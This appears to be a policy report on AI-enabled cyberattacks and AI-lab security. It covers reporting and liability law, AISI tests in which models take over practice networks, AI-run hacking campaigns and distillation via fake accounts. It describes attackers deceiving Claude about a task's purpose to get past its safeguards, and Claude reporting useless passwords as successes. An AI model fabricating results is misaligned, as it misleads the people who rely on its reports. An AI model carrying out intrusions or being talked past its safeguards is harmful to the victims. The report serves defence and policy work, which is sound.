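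Even in 2028, the act will do little about old equipment. Most of its duties do not apply to products already on the market before December 2027, unless the maker substantially changes those products. A router sold in 2028 could also stop receiving updates in 2033 and stay in use for years afterward.

Security researchers have criticised the 24-hour rule because it makes companies tell government bodies about flaws that nobody has fixed yet. More people then know the secret, and intelligence agencies might want to use it. The PHP leak makes this worry more credible, since the secret got out through people who were trying to help. But the act lets an authority delay passing on a report for security reasons, and the rule applies only when attackers already know about the flaw, so the extra risk is probably smaller than the benefit of warning other countries.

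### The American reporting law

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires organisations in critical sectors to tell CISA within 72 hours if they suffer a serious break-in, and within 24 hours if they pay a ransom.

These duties are still not in force, because they begin only once CISA issues a final rule. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline and then aimed for May 2026.

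The draft would cover about 316,000 organisations but leave out most small businesses, probably including Harrow. That would spare a firm of forty people some paperwork during a crisis, but CISA would hear less about attacks on the firms least able to defend themselves. An attacker who used AI to break into thousands of small firms might not trigger any compulsory reports.

The act also addresses the fear of lawsuits that makes companies reluctant to disclose. Nobody can sue a company merely for filing a required report, and courts cannot admit the report as evidence. But the duty to report falls on the organisation that suffers the incident. If an AI company's agent broke into a hospital, the hospital would have to report it, while the act would not require the AI company to tell anyone. A separate rule for AI developers would still be necessary.

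### Liability for insecure software

Software makers usually exclude liability in their licence terms, so their customers bear most of the cost of flaws. President Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 proposed a law to stop makers with market power from excluding all liability by contract and to set higher standards of care for software in high-risk uses. A "safe harbor" would protect companies from lawsuits if they developed their products securely. Congress has not passed such a law.

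The economic argument for making software makers liable resembles the one for AI developers. Suppose a $1 million review would have found a flaw in a program with 20,000 business customers. If 1% of them suffer a break-in because of the flaw and lose $200,000 each, they lose $40 million in total. Under Learned Hand's test, the maker should have paid for the review, but the maker saves $1 million by skipping it if courts uphold its licence terms. Customers cannot easily punish the maker by buying something else, because they have no good way to compare two programs' security before buying.

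AI strengthens this argument by making reviews cheaper. In the same example, a maker with only 200 customers would prevent an expected loss of $400,000, which is too little to justify a $1 million review. If a model could do the review for $50,000, skipping it would be careless. But small makers would need access to a good enough model.

Makers can fairly object that every program has flaws and that customers also make mistakes. A safe harbour would probably protect Harrow's supplier if the supplier had reviewed its code properly and released the fix promptly. Harrow would then bear more of the loss.

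Biden's strategy would not have held open-source developers responsible for components that other companies build into commercial products. That seems right for PHP, whose developers earn nothing from most of the websites that depend on them. According to Whittaker, the PHP Foundation receives more and more reports of flaws while its number of contributors stays about the same. The foundation used a grant to set up a security team in May, and it wants the companies that run on PHP to pay for more (PHP Foundation, 2026). Liability could push firms that sell PHP-based products to contribute. It would do less to persuade a shop that uses PHP only for its own website, so public money like the German grant would still be necessary.

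## How much has AI changed break-ins?

No wave of break-ins followed the PHP flaws in October, yet a month later Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks that used AI. How quickly legislators need to act depends on what caused that rise. They have time to write rules carefully if AI mostly speeds up attacks that an ordinary software update would stop, but delay would do much more harm if AI lets people carry out attacks they couldn't before.

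Tests of AI models show what a model can do under conditions the testers choose, and investigations of particular hacking campaigns show what some attackers have done with AI. Only counts of break-ins can show whether organisations suffer more of them than they used to, and these counts are the weakest of the three kinds of evidence.

### Tests up to May 2026

The simplest tests the UK's AISI uses are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

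Each challenge tests one skill, whereas a real intruder has to combine many. AISI therefore built the 32-step company network that Mythos Preview took over in three of ten attempts in April. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed six fewer steps on average. A month later a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

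Ten attempts are too few to measure such a difference well. A model with a 45% chance of success per attempt would succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and in six or more about as often. The newer version also took over a second network, designed around industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. No model had done that before, which is better evidence of improvement. Mythos Preview had therefore become better at hacking without a change of name, and a law that required a single test before release could miss such an improvement.

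AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. If it doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(t ÷ d)

where H₀ is the length at the start. In November 2025 AISI put d at eight months, which would turn 16 minutes into 45 minutes a year later. By February 2026 it had revised d to 4.7 months, which would give 94 minutes. METR's results for general software tasks imply a similar figure of 4.2 months.

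A trend that changes this much in three months is a poor basis for forecasts. AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well on those that the tests could no longer measure their limits.

### A harder network

By December AISI had a much harder test, the Zero Energy network, which two OpenAI models took over in every completed run. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and that the NCSC helped to review its defences. Antipov (2026) reports in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* that the work took five months.

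The models had to gain control of the company's research systems without any guidance from AISI. They formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took about a third of the time and cost about two-fifths as much.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, which is also stronger statistical evidence than the results from April and May. A model that succeeds 75% of the time would have only a 3% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But this reliability was measured on one network, which differed from a real company's in several ways.

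| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Software blocked some attacks automatically, but no security team investigated alarms or responded to them | Made the attack easier |
| One group of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Made the attack easier |
| A mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended | Made the attack easier |
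| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines | Unclear, because cloud services can add obstacles, while users' mistakes and old machines give an intruder more ways in |
| The models had no human help | Made the attack harder |

The missing security team matters most. Suppose an intruder needs 32 steps to take over a network, and each step has a 5% chance of alerting somebody who then stops the attack. Even if every step would otherwise work, the intruder finishes only 19% of the time (0.95³²). If the chance of an alert is 1% per step, the intruder finishes 72% of the time. So a model's success against a defended network depends heavily on how well it avoids detection.

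Models seem to be improving much less at evading detection than at other parts of a break-in. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 52% on evading detection, against 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets.

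Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI nevertheless places GPT-6 Astra in the highest category of its own safety framework, the first of its models to reach it. Both assessments can be right, because a model qualifies under OpenAI's definition if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. Gooding reports that the model found exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems, which it could do without being able to take over a well-guarded company.

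AISI's results are also for models without their safeguards. OpenAI says that with safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At a 91.5% refusal rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one through. The real chance is probably lower, because real attempts resemble one another and OpenAI treats suspicious accounts more strictly. These safeguards don't stop a criminal who runs an open-weight model.

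AISI's practice networks had no defenders, which should reassure large companies more than small ones. A bank has people watching its network all night, but a small firm like Harrow Billing probably does not, so its network is quite similar to AISI's in this respect.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports only "a handful" of confirmed break-ins and estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

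People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to the break-in, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. The group deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and relied mostly on ordinary security tools that anyone can obtain.

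If people do 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff can handle at most five to ten times as many targets. This would be a large gain for a spy agency, though it does not make any single attack more likely to succeed. The operators also had to spend time checking Claude's results, because it reported obtaining passwords that turned out to be useless and presented public information as important discoveries.

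Some outside experts doubted the report. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the attackers had not invented anything new. When Senator Chris Murphy cited the campaign as a reason to regulate AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence were deceiving him. Meta itself published open-weight models, so LeCun had an interest in the outcome too.

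Anthropic's report is hard to check because it names no victims and leaves out the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders could have looked for in their own records. Anthropic based the figure of 80 to 90% on the speed and volume of requests to Claude. It could not see what the group did without Claude, so people may have done more of the work than it estimated.

These are good reasons to distrust the percentage, but weaker reasons to doubt that the campaign happened. The report advertised Claude's abilities, but it also disclosed that spies had misused the product and that Claude had invented results. AISI's later tests also make the account more plausible, though AISI tested stronger models than the group had in 2025.

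### Break-ins at more than 100 companies

The evidence is better for the campaign that hit more than 100 companies this autumn, because outsiders could observe it. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found about two dozen copies of an AI platform called Cairn that attackers had accidentally left open to the internet. Reuters then identified the victims from one hacker's records (*How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks*, carried by Claims Journal, 2026).

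That hacker, who spoke Chinese, began on 25 September with instructions of fewer than 100 characters. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 websites and broken into more than 100. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. The agents appear to have used models from Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, at a total cost of about $5,000. In 2025 the Chinese state group still had people approving each major step, whereas this hacker left almost everything to the agents. Fagerland, who has worked in the field for nearly three decades, was impressed by some of the agents' methods.

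The low cost of these attacks matters more than their cleverness. A criminal can expect to profit only from victims worth more than the cost of attacking one site divided by the chance of success. This hacker spent about $4 on each site and got into roughly one in twelve, so each successful break-in cost about $50. Suppose a person working without AI had the same success rate but needed ten hours per site at $30 an hour. Each success would then cost $3,600. With AI, victims worth between $50 and $3,600 become profitable to attack, and that range probably includes many small businesses that criminals used to ignore.

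The calculation leaves out the cost of selling stolen data or negotiating a ransom, which AI may not have reduced much. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. The farm equipment maker Deere found no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the break-in affected a separate website that held only product support information.

Other campaigns did more harm. The Israeli firm Gambit Security documented AI-driven break-ins at 25 companies in September, in which criminals stole at least 600,000 credit card records. In South Korea, attackers used ARTEX, an AI hacking tool released this summer, to take personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions, according to an FBI alert reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The security company TrendAI analysed three more campaigns, including one in which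 attackers directed 44 AI agents at targets in Japan, as described in The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

By contrast, only 6.5% of the accounts that Anthropic banned in the year to March 2026 had used AI to spread through a victim's network. But the two samples are not comparable, because Anthropic sees only the customers it catches, while Fagerland found people who had forgotten to secure their own tools. More careful criminals would appear in neither sample. These cases prove that AI agents can break into real companies cheaply and with little supervision, but they cannot show what share of all break-ins happens this way.

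### What the counts showed before and after September

Over the summer, people who looked at break-ins as a whole found little change. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, concluded that AI was not transforming cybercrime. Root Evidence, a security company, looked in its data for a "vulnpocalypse" but did not see one. Some people had predicted this surge in attacks for the period after Mythos arrived and before the flaws it could find were fixed. Ciaran Martin, who cited both findings in September, added that advanced AI was still expensive and hard for criminals to get.

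On 22 September, Alexander Martin reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, expected such a rise because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders, whose automated systems are not yet reliable enough to act alone.

The NCSC changed its message in its report of 24 November, though it did not publish a figure for the rise. It said that the attackers' tools gave them no abilities beyond a typical attacker's, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Alexander Martin reports that the agency also found the attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, which agrees with Irregular's results on evasion. The NCSC warned that later tools might be quieter.

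Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from fewer than seven to about 52. Japanese companies have been legally required to report such breaches since 2022, so a change in the law does not explain the increase.

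One break-in can lead to many reports, however. When an intruder gets into a supplier that holds data for many companies, each of those companies may have to report the breach. If a single break-in at a shared supplier had produced 500 of the 830 reports, the total would be 331 separate break-ins, about three times the spring rate rather than eight. Companies that have read about AI attacks may also search their systems more carefully and find intruders they would otherwise have missed.

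The FBI issued its first alert about ARTEX on 13 November. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that some intruders using it went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours, and that it let people with little technical skill attack many targets at once. On 5 December, the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which described AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. The targets included government and law enforcement.

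As with the NCSC's statement, it is hard to tell from these warnings how large the problem is. The FBI named no victims in December and did not say how many incidents there were, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), and people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. One count found 8,427 ARTEX control pages exposed on the internet between June and late November, but security researchers also run the tool, so the figure measures its spread rather than the number of attacks.

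The summer studies and the autumn warnings do not necessarily conflict. The FBI dates the criminal use of ARTEX to August, so studies that Ciaran Martin could cite on 10 September were unlikely to capture its effects. Their conclusion was probably right for the months they covered, but it went out of date unusually fast.

### How much of the rise did AI cause?

Even a perfect count of the break-ins that involved AI would not show how many AI caused, because some of the attackers would have broken in anyway. Suppose a country had 100 break-ins a month in the spring, all by hand, and 300 a month in the autumn, 240 of them involving AI. Break-ins by hand fell from 100 to 60, presumably because the attackers behind the other 40 now use AI. AI therefore added at most 200 break-ins a month, or two-thirds of the autumn total, although it was involved in 80%. If other causes, such as newly discovered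 flaws, would have raised the monthly total to 150 without AI, then AI added 150, or half.

People can also mistake technical failures for AI attacks. In mid-November, Microsoft's office software, the American air traffic system and several large banks all suffered disruptions within days of the FBI's first alert. Some people suspected a connection, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials linked none of these outages to ARTEX or to any cyberattack. Investigators had already found ordinary technical faults behind several of them.

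The theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, is a harder case. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from it. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, according to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (The Record, 2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

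People disagree about what the AI tool contributed. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), security executive Ori Segal points out that the tool belonged to Binance and argues that the hackers needed no AI for the other steps. The new element, he says, was the victim's use of AI. The group's history supports this view. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, more than a year before any model took over AISI's 32-step network. But without the tool to misuse, the hackers might not have found a way in.

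Whether analysts count this one theft as AI-enabled could greatly change the statistics. If all other AI-enabled thefts that autumn had cost $200 million, including Binance would raise the total to $6.5 billion, more than 30 times as much. The classification also matters for law. A duty on companies to secure the AI tools they use might have protected Binance from the misuse of a tool it had installed itself, but restricting hackers' access to leading models would not have.

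AI probably caused a substantial part of the autumn rise in ordinary break-ins. The rise came a few weeks after the release of cheap tools, and the campaign that Fagerland watched shows that one person could attack more than a thousand sites for the price of a used car. Agencies in several countries also independently reported similar changes. The evidence that AI has made break-ins more harmful on average is much weaker. Most of the known campaigns exploited familiar weaknesses, and AI's role is most doubtful in the largest theft.

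The NCSC's assessment that the attackers' tools were nothing new may not hold for long. A week later, the agency responded to AISI's latest results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two statements are compatible because they describe different models. In November the NCSC was describing criminals who mostly used cheap open-weight models or resold access, while AISI had tested two of OpenAI's strongest models with their safeguards off. The gap between the criminals' models and the ones AISI tested is a rough guide to how much worse attacks could become if criminals got models that good.

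### What data would settle the question

Governments could answer much of the question with better records. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) draws partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders have to take some of its judgements on trust. An American count would be easier to check if the 2022 reporting act were in force, but the duty to report would have to cover small firms, or at least a representative sample of them. Each report would need to include:

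- how the intruder got in, and whether a fix for that weakness already existed
- how long the intruder took to get from the first entry to the goal
- what evidence there is that AI took part, and how strong it is
- what the victim lost
- whether the break-in began at a supplier, so that analysts count it only once

Investigators often infer the use of AI from speed. The FBI lists fast decisions and rapid changes after a failed attempt among the signs. But a skilled person with ordinary automated tools can also work quickly, and an AI agent can work slowly, so investigators who rely on speed alone will sometimes suspect AI where none was used and sometimes miss it. AI companies could help by checking whether an attack matches activity on their own services, as Anthropic did in 2025, but nobody has activity records for a model that a criminal runs privately.

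Decoy servers avoid some of these problems because counting attacks on them does not depend on victims noticing or reporting anything. If researchers kept 1,000 identical decoys online from year to year, the number of attacks on them would show whether attempts are increasing, though not how much damage real companies suffer.

AISI did not test how much its models would help a human attacker, but an experiment could measure this directly. AISI could ask two groups of inexperienced volunteers to break into a practice network and give only one group an AI model. If the model raised the success rate from 10% to 30%, a trial with about 60 people in each group would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A second trial could add a security team that responds to alarms. Zero Energy had no such team, but AISI said in April that it planned to include one in future tests.

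The answers would also affect which laws make sense. If the records begin to show agents using previously unknown flaws, or breaking into companies with good security teams, software updates will protect people less and the case for testing and restricting models before release will be much stronger.

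## What has been taken from AI companies, and how?

The publicly known losses from AI companies are internal documents, staff data, access to an unreleased model, and many millions of answers that models gave to customers. No frontier developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. Proposals for security at AI companies concentrate on weights, but a rule that protected only weights would not have prevented any of the known losses.

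### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential files to his personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) adds that the files included designs for chips that would make Google less dependent on Nvidia.

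While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of that and threw out the seven espionage counts. He upheld the trade-secret counts, which carry up to ten years each,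 compared with fifteen for espionage. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The court had scheduled sentencing for 1 September, and by October Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Prosecutors had real evidence for the espionage counts. Ding had cited China's national AI policies to investors, and had applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's government, proposing to help China reach internationally competitive computing power. If that evidence is not enough to prove espionage, the offence will rarely apply to employees who mainly want to get rich, even when their plans suit a foreign government.

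On 19 October the State Department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2023 law, to sanction Ding's company, the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus, and three entities connected to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. The act covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, so officials did not have to prove that anybody meant to help Beijing. But the sanctions came three and a half years after Ding's last upload.

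A limit on outgoing data, one of the better protections for weights, would not have stopped Ding. If each page took up 100 kilobytes, two thousand pages would total 200 megabytes, which a 1-megabit-per-second connection could send in under half an hour. Google would have had a better chance of stopping him if it had shared the files with fewer people or noticed a year of uploads to a private account. RAND recommends both kinds of measure for protecting insights, but no American law requires them. Vetting new employees would probably not have helped, because Ding began copying files three years after he was hired, when the first start-up was trying to recruit him.

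### The recorder at OpenAI

OpenAI found a hidden recording device in one of its San Francisco offices on about 30 September 2026 (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room*, 2026). The company told the FBI and dismissed an engineer, Lacsina (*OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*). Federal agents arrested him on 9 October. Officials say the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). Lacsina has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng.

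Executives regularly use the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, reports that the engineer joined in July 2025 and was not authorized to attend those meetings. OpenAI believes the device had been in place for about two days.

If the allegation is true, the engineer tried to steal insights by listening to people, which network security cannot prevent. Staff found the device by looking behind a television. TechSpot also reports that OpenAI saw no sign of access to model weights. The engineer faces up to five years in prison, half the maximum for one of Ding's remaining counts. Federal law also punishes attempts to steal trade secrets, but prosecutors would have to show that he was after them.

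### Break-ins through suppliers

In October, Cathedral, a security start-up founded by four former members of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents got in through software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, including some about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems but said that these did not include source code, weights or customers' conversations.

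Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic has no evidence that anyone else used the same weaknesses.

Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security, and Anthropic's customers trust it with their data. But they agree on how Cathedral got in, and that is the most useful fact for legislators. The test is weaker evidence of how safe the weights were, because Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, and a spy would have gone further. Salary records could help a foreign intelligence service choose employees to bribe, so an intrusion that reaches no technology can still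 lead to the kind of theft that Ding committed.

Cathedral's legal position is unclear. Chowdhary describes the test as part of Anthropic's authorised programme for outside researchers, but Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that a third party owns or operates. Anthropic's permission would therefore not cover a supplier's software, and the entry might violate the CFAA if the supplier did not consent. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research.

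In April, members of an online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, also through a supplier. Anthropic was then offering the model only to the partners in Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that one of the forum members worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group also used information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training and recruiting start-up. Anthropic found no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor.

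These people could use the model, but nothing suggests that they had a copy of it. This matters because a developer can close an account but cannot take back stolen weights. Laws that require outside evaluation before release would give more outsiders access to unreleased models, so they would also need to set security duties for the evaluators. A standard that covered only the developer's own network would not have applied to this incident or Cathedral's.

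### The record on stolen weights

The public cases closest to a theft of weights involved less capable models. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online within about a week. In early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. In both cases the weights leaked from people who had received them lawfully, so stronger security on the developer's servers would not have prevented the leaks.

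The distillation campaigns are some indirect evidence that Chinese AI companies do not have the weights of the leading American models. A company with its own copy of Claude could ask it as many questions as it liked in private, and would have little reason to maintain thousands of fake accounts. But the campaigns are not evidence about whether an intelligence service has the weights, because it might keep a stolen model for its own hackers without telling the country's AI companies.

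### The distillation campaigns

Most of the public figures on distillation come from Anthropic. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. In June, the company told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 more between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Taiwanese report, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). By September, it had accused seven Chinese laboratories, including Xiaomi's, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

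| Announced in 2026 | Accused company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba, in one campaign | 151 million |

The September figure may include the June one, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

Campaigns of this size can be hard to notice. In the campaign announced in June, each account averaged only about 26 exchanges a day over 45 days, which an ordinary customer could easily exceed. Anthropic therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of versions of one request. It says it traced the February campaigns using internet addresses, account records that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and information from other companies.

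This evidence seems good enough to show that large campaigns took place, but the exact counts are less certain. Anthropic says that the resellers who supply the accounts mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so the totals depend on how well Anthropic separated the two. Some of the exchanges may also have come from engineers at the accused companies using Claude to write code. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. That fits a plan to copy the best model available, but programmers also tend to switch when a better model comes out.

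OpenAI has complained of similar campaigns against its own systems, and the two companies now work with Google through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to detect them. On 8 September three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, supported the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies, adding StepFun and Z.ai to the four in the table, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Their advisory recommended ways to make distillation harder but imposed no penalties.

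DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations. In June, Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese industry research institute, accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). China's commerce ministry called the September advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American developers also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

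The ministry is right that the technique is common, and Anthropic and the American agencies call it legitimate. But a company doesn't need anyone's permission to distil its own model. In its reply, the ministry does not address the fake accounts, or the stolen credit cards that ClawBeat says some of the campaigns used.

### How much ability distillation transfers

The American agencies say distillation has let the accused companies develop models much faster and more cheaply. They may be right, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much of China's progress came from distillation.

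DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model describes training a smaller model on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked answers to reasoning problems. The smaller model scored 72.6% on a difficult high-school mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. The same starting model scored only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead, without R1's answers.

So fewer than a million answers can transfer a lot of skill. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are about a fifth of that number, while the Alibaba campaign announced in June had 36 times as many. These volumes were probably enough to improve the skills the campaigns targeted, including coding and the use of software tools, which an AI agent also needs to break into a network.

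The experiment may still overstate how much a company gains from Claude. DeepSeek's researchers had R1's complete reasoning, whereas closed developers hide much of their models' reasoning. The smaller model also started far behind R1, and a company whose model is already close to Claude has less to gain. Success in mathematics competitions may not predict success at hacking, because hacking takes many steps and the agent has to react to what it finds.

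A government laboratory such as AISI could help settle how much distillation spreads hacking ability. It could train one copy of an open-weight model on Claude's answers and another on the same number of answers from freely available models, then test both on its practice networks. If the first copy gained control of twice as many networks as the second, distillation would be a serious way for hacking ability to spread. If the two did equally well, governments could treat distillation mainly as a commercial dispute.

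### Why distillation fits no law well

Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Trade-secret law only partly settles this. It permits reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to learn a secret, which helps a developer whose model's answers went to fake accounts. Identifying the secret is harder, because a developer sells its model's answers to any customer it accepts, and so no single answer is secret.

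*Compulife v. Newman*, a case about insurance quotes, suggests a way around this. Anybody could get a free quote from Compulife's website, but a competitor used an automated program to collect more than 43 million of them. In 2020 a federal appeals court said that taking so many could violate trade-secret law even though each quote was public. A developer could argue the same about 28.8 million answers. The comparison is imperfect, because by collecting the quotes the competitor copied a large part of a secret database, while a model's answers are not pieces of its weights. Copyright offers little help, since American law does not protect work without a human author.

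Contract law seems to fit better, because the developers' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on the answers, but it may be hard to enforce. The person who accepted the terms may be a reseller using a false name, and the company training a competing model can say that it never agreed to them. If that company bought transcripts from a reseller, as ClawBeat reports some did, it may never have dealt with Anthropic. Anthropic would also have to prove its losses and find a court whose judgment the company could not ignore. For now, Anthropic relies mainly on closing accounts, which the resellers soon replace.

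The stolen credit cards don't raise this problem, because using one is fraud. But that law covers only how a company paid for its access, so a company that did the same copying with its own money would not break it.

Export law has a different gap, because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not normally treat remote use of software as an export, and its rules depend heavily on where the customer is. The Taiwanese report describes a Financial Times story of 9 July in which OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supply advanced AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms it links to China's military, though Alibaba is contesting its listing. The sales are lawful because the export rules treat Singapore differently from China. OpenAI says it blocks access from China but allows some Chinese-owned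 companies to use its services from approved countries. Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

These sales make it harder to call access itself theft. If an American developer sells millions of answers to a company's Singapore office, the government has little reason to object when the parent company sees them. Congress could reasonably make it an offence to collect answers by deception in order to train a competing model, without restricting honest customers or academic researchers. The offence would cover both resellers and the companies that hire them, although most of the defendants would still be in China.

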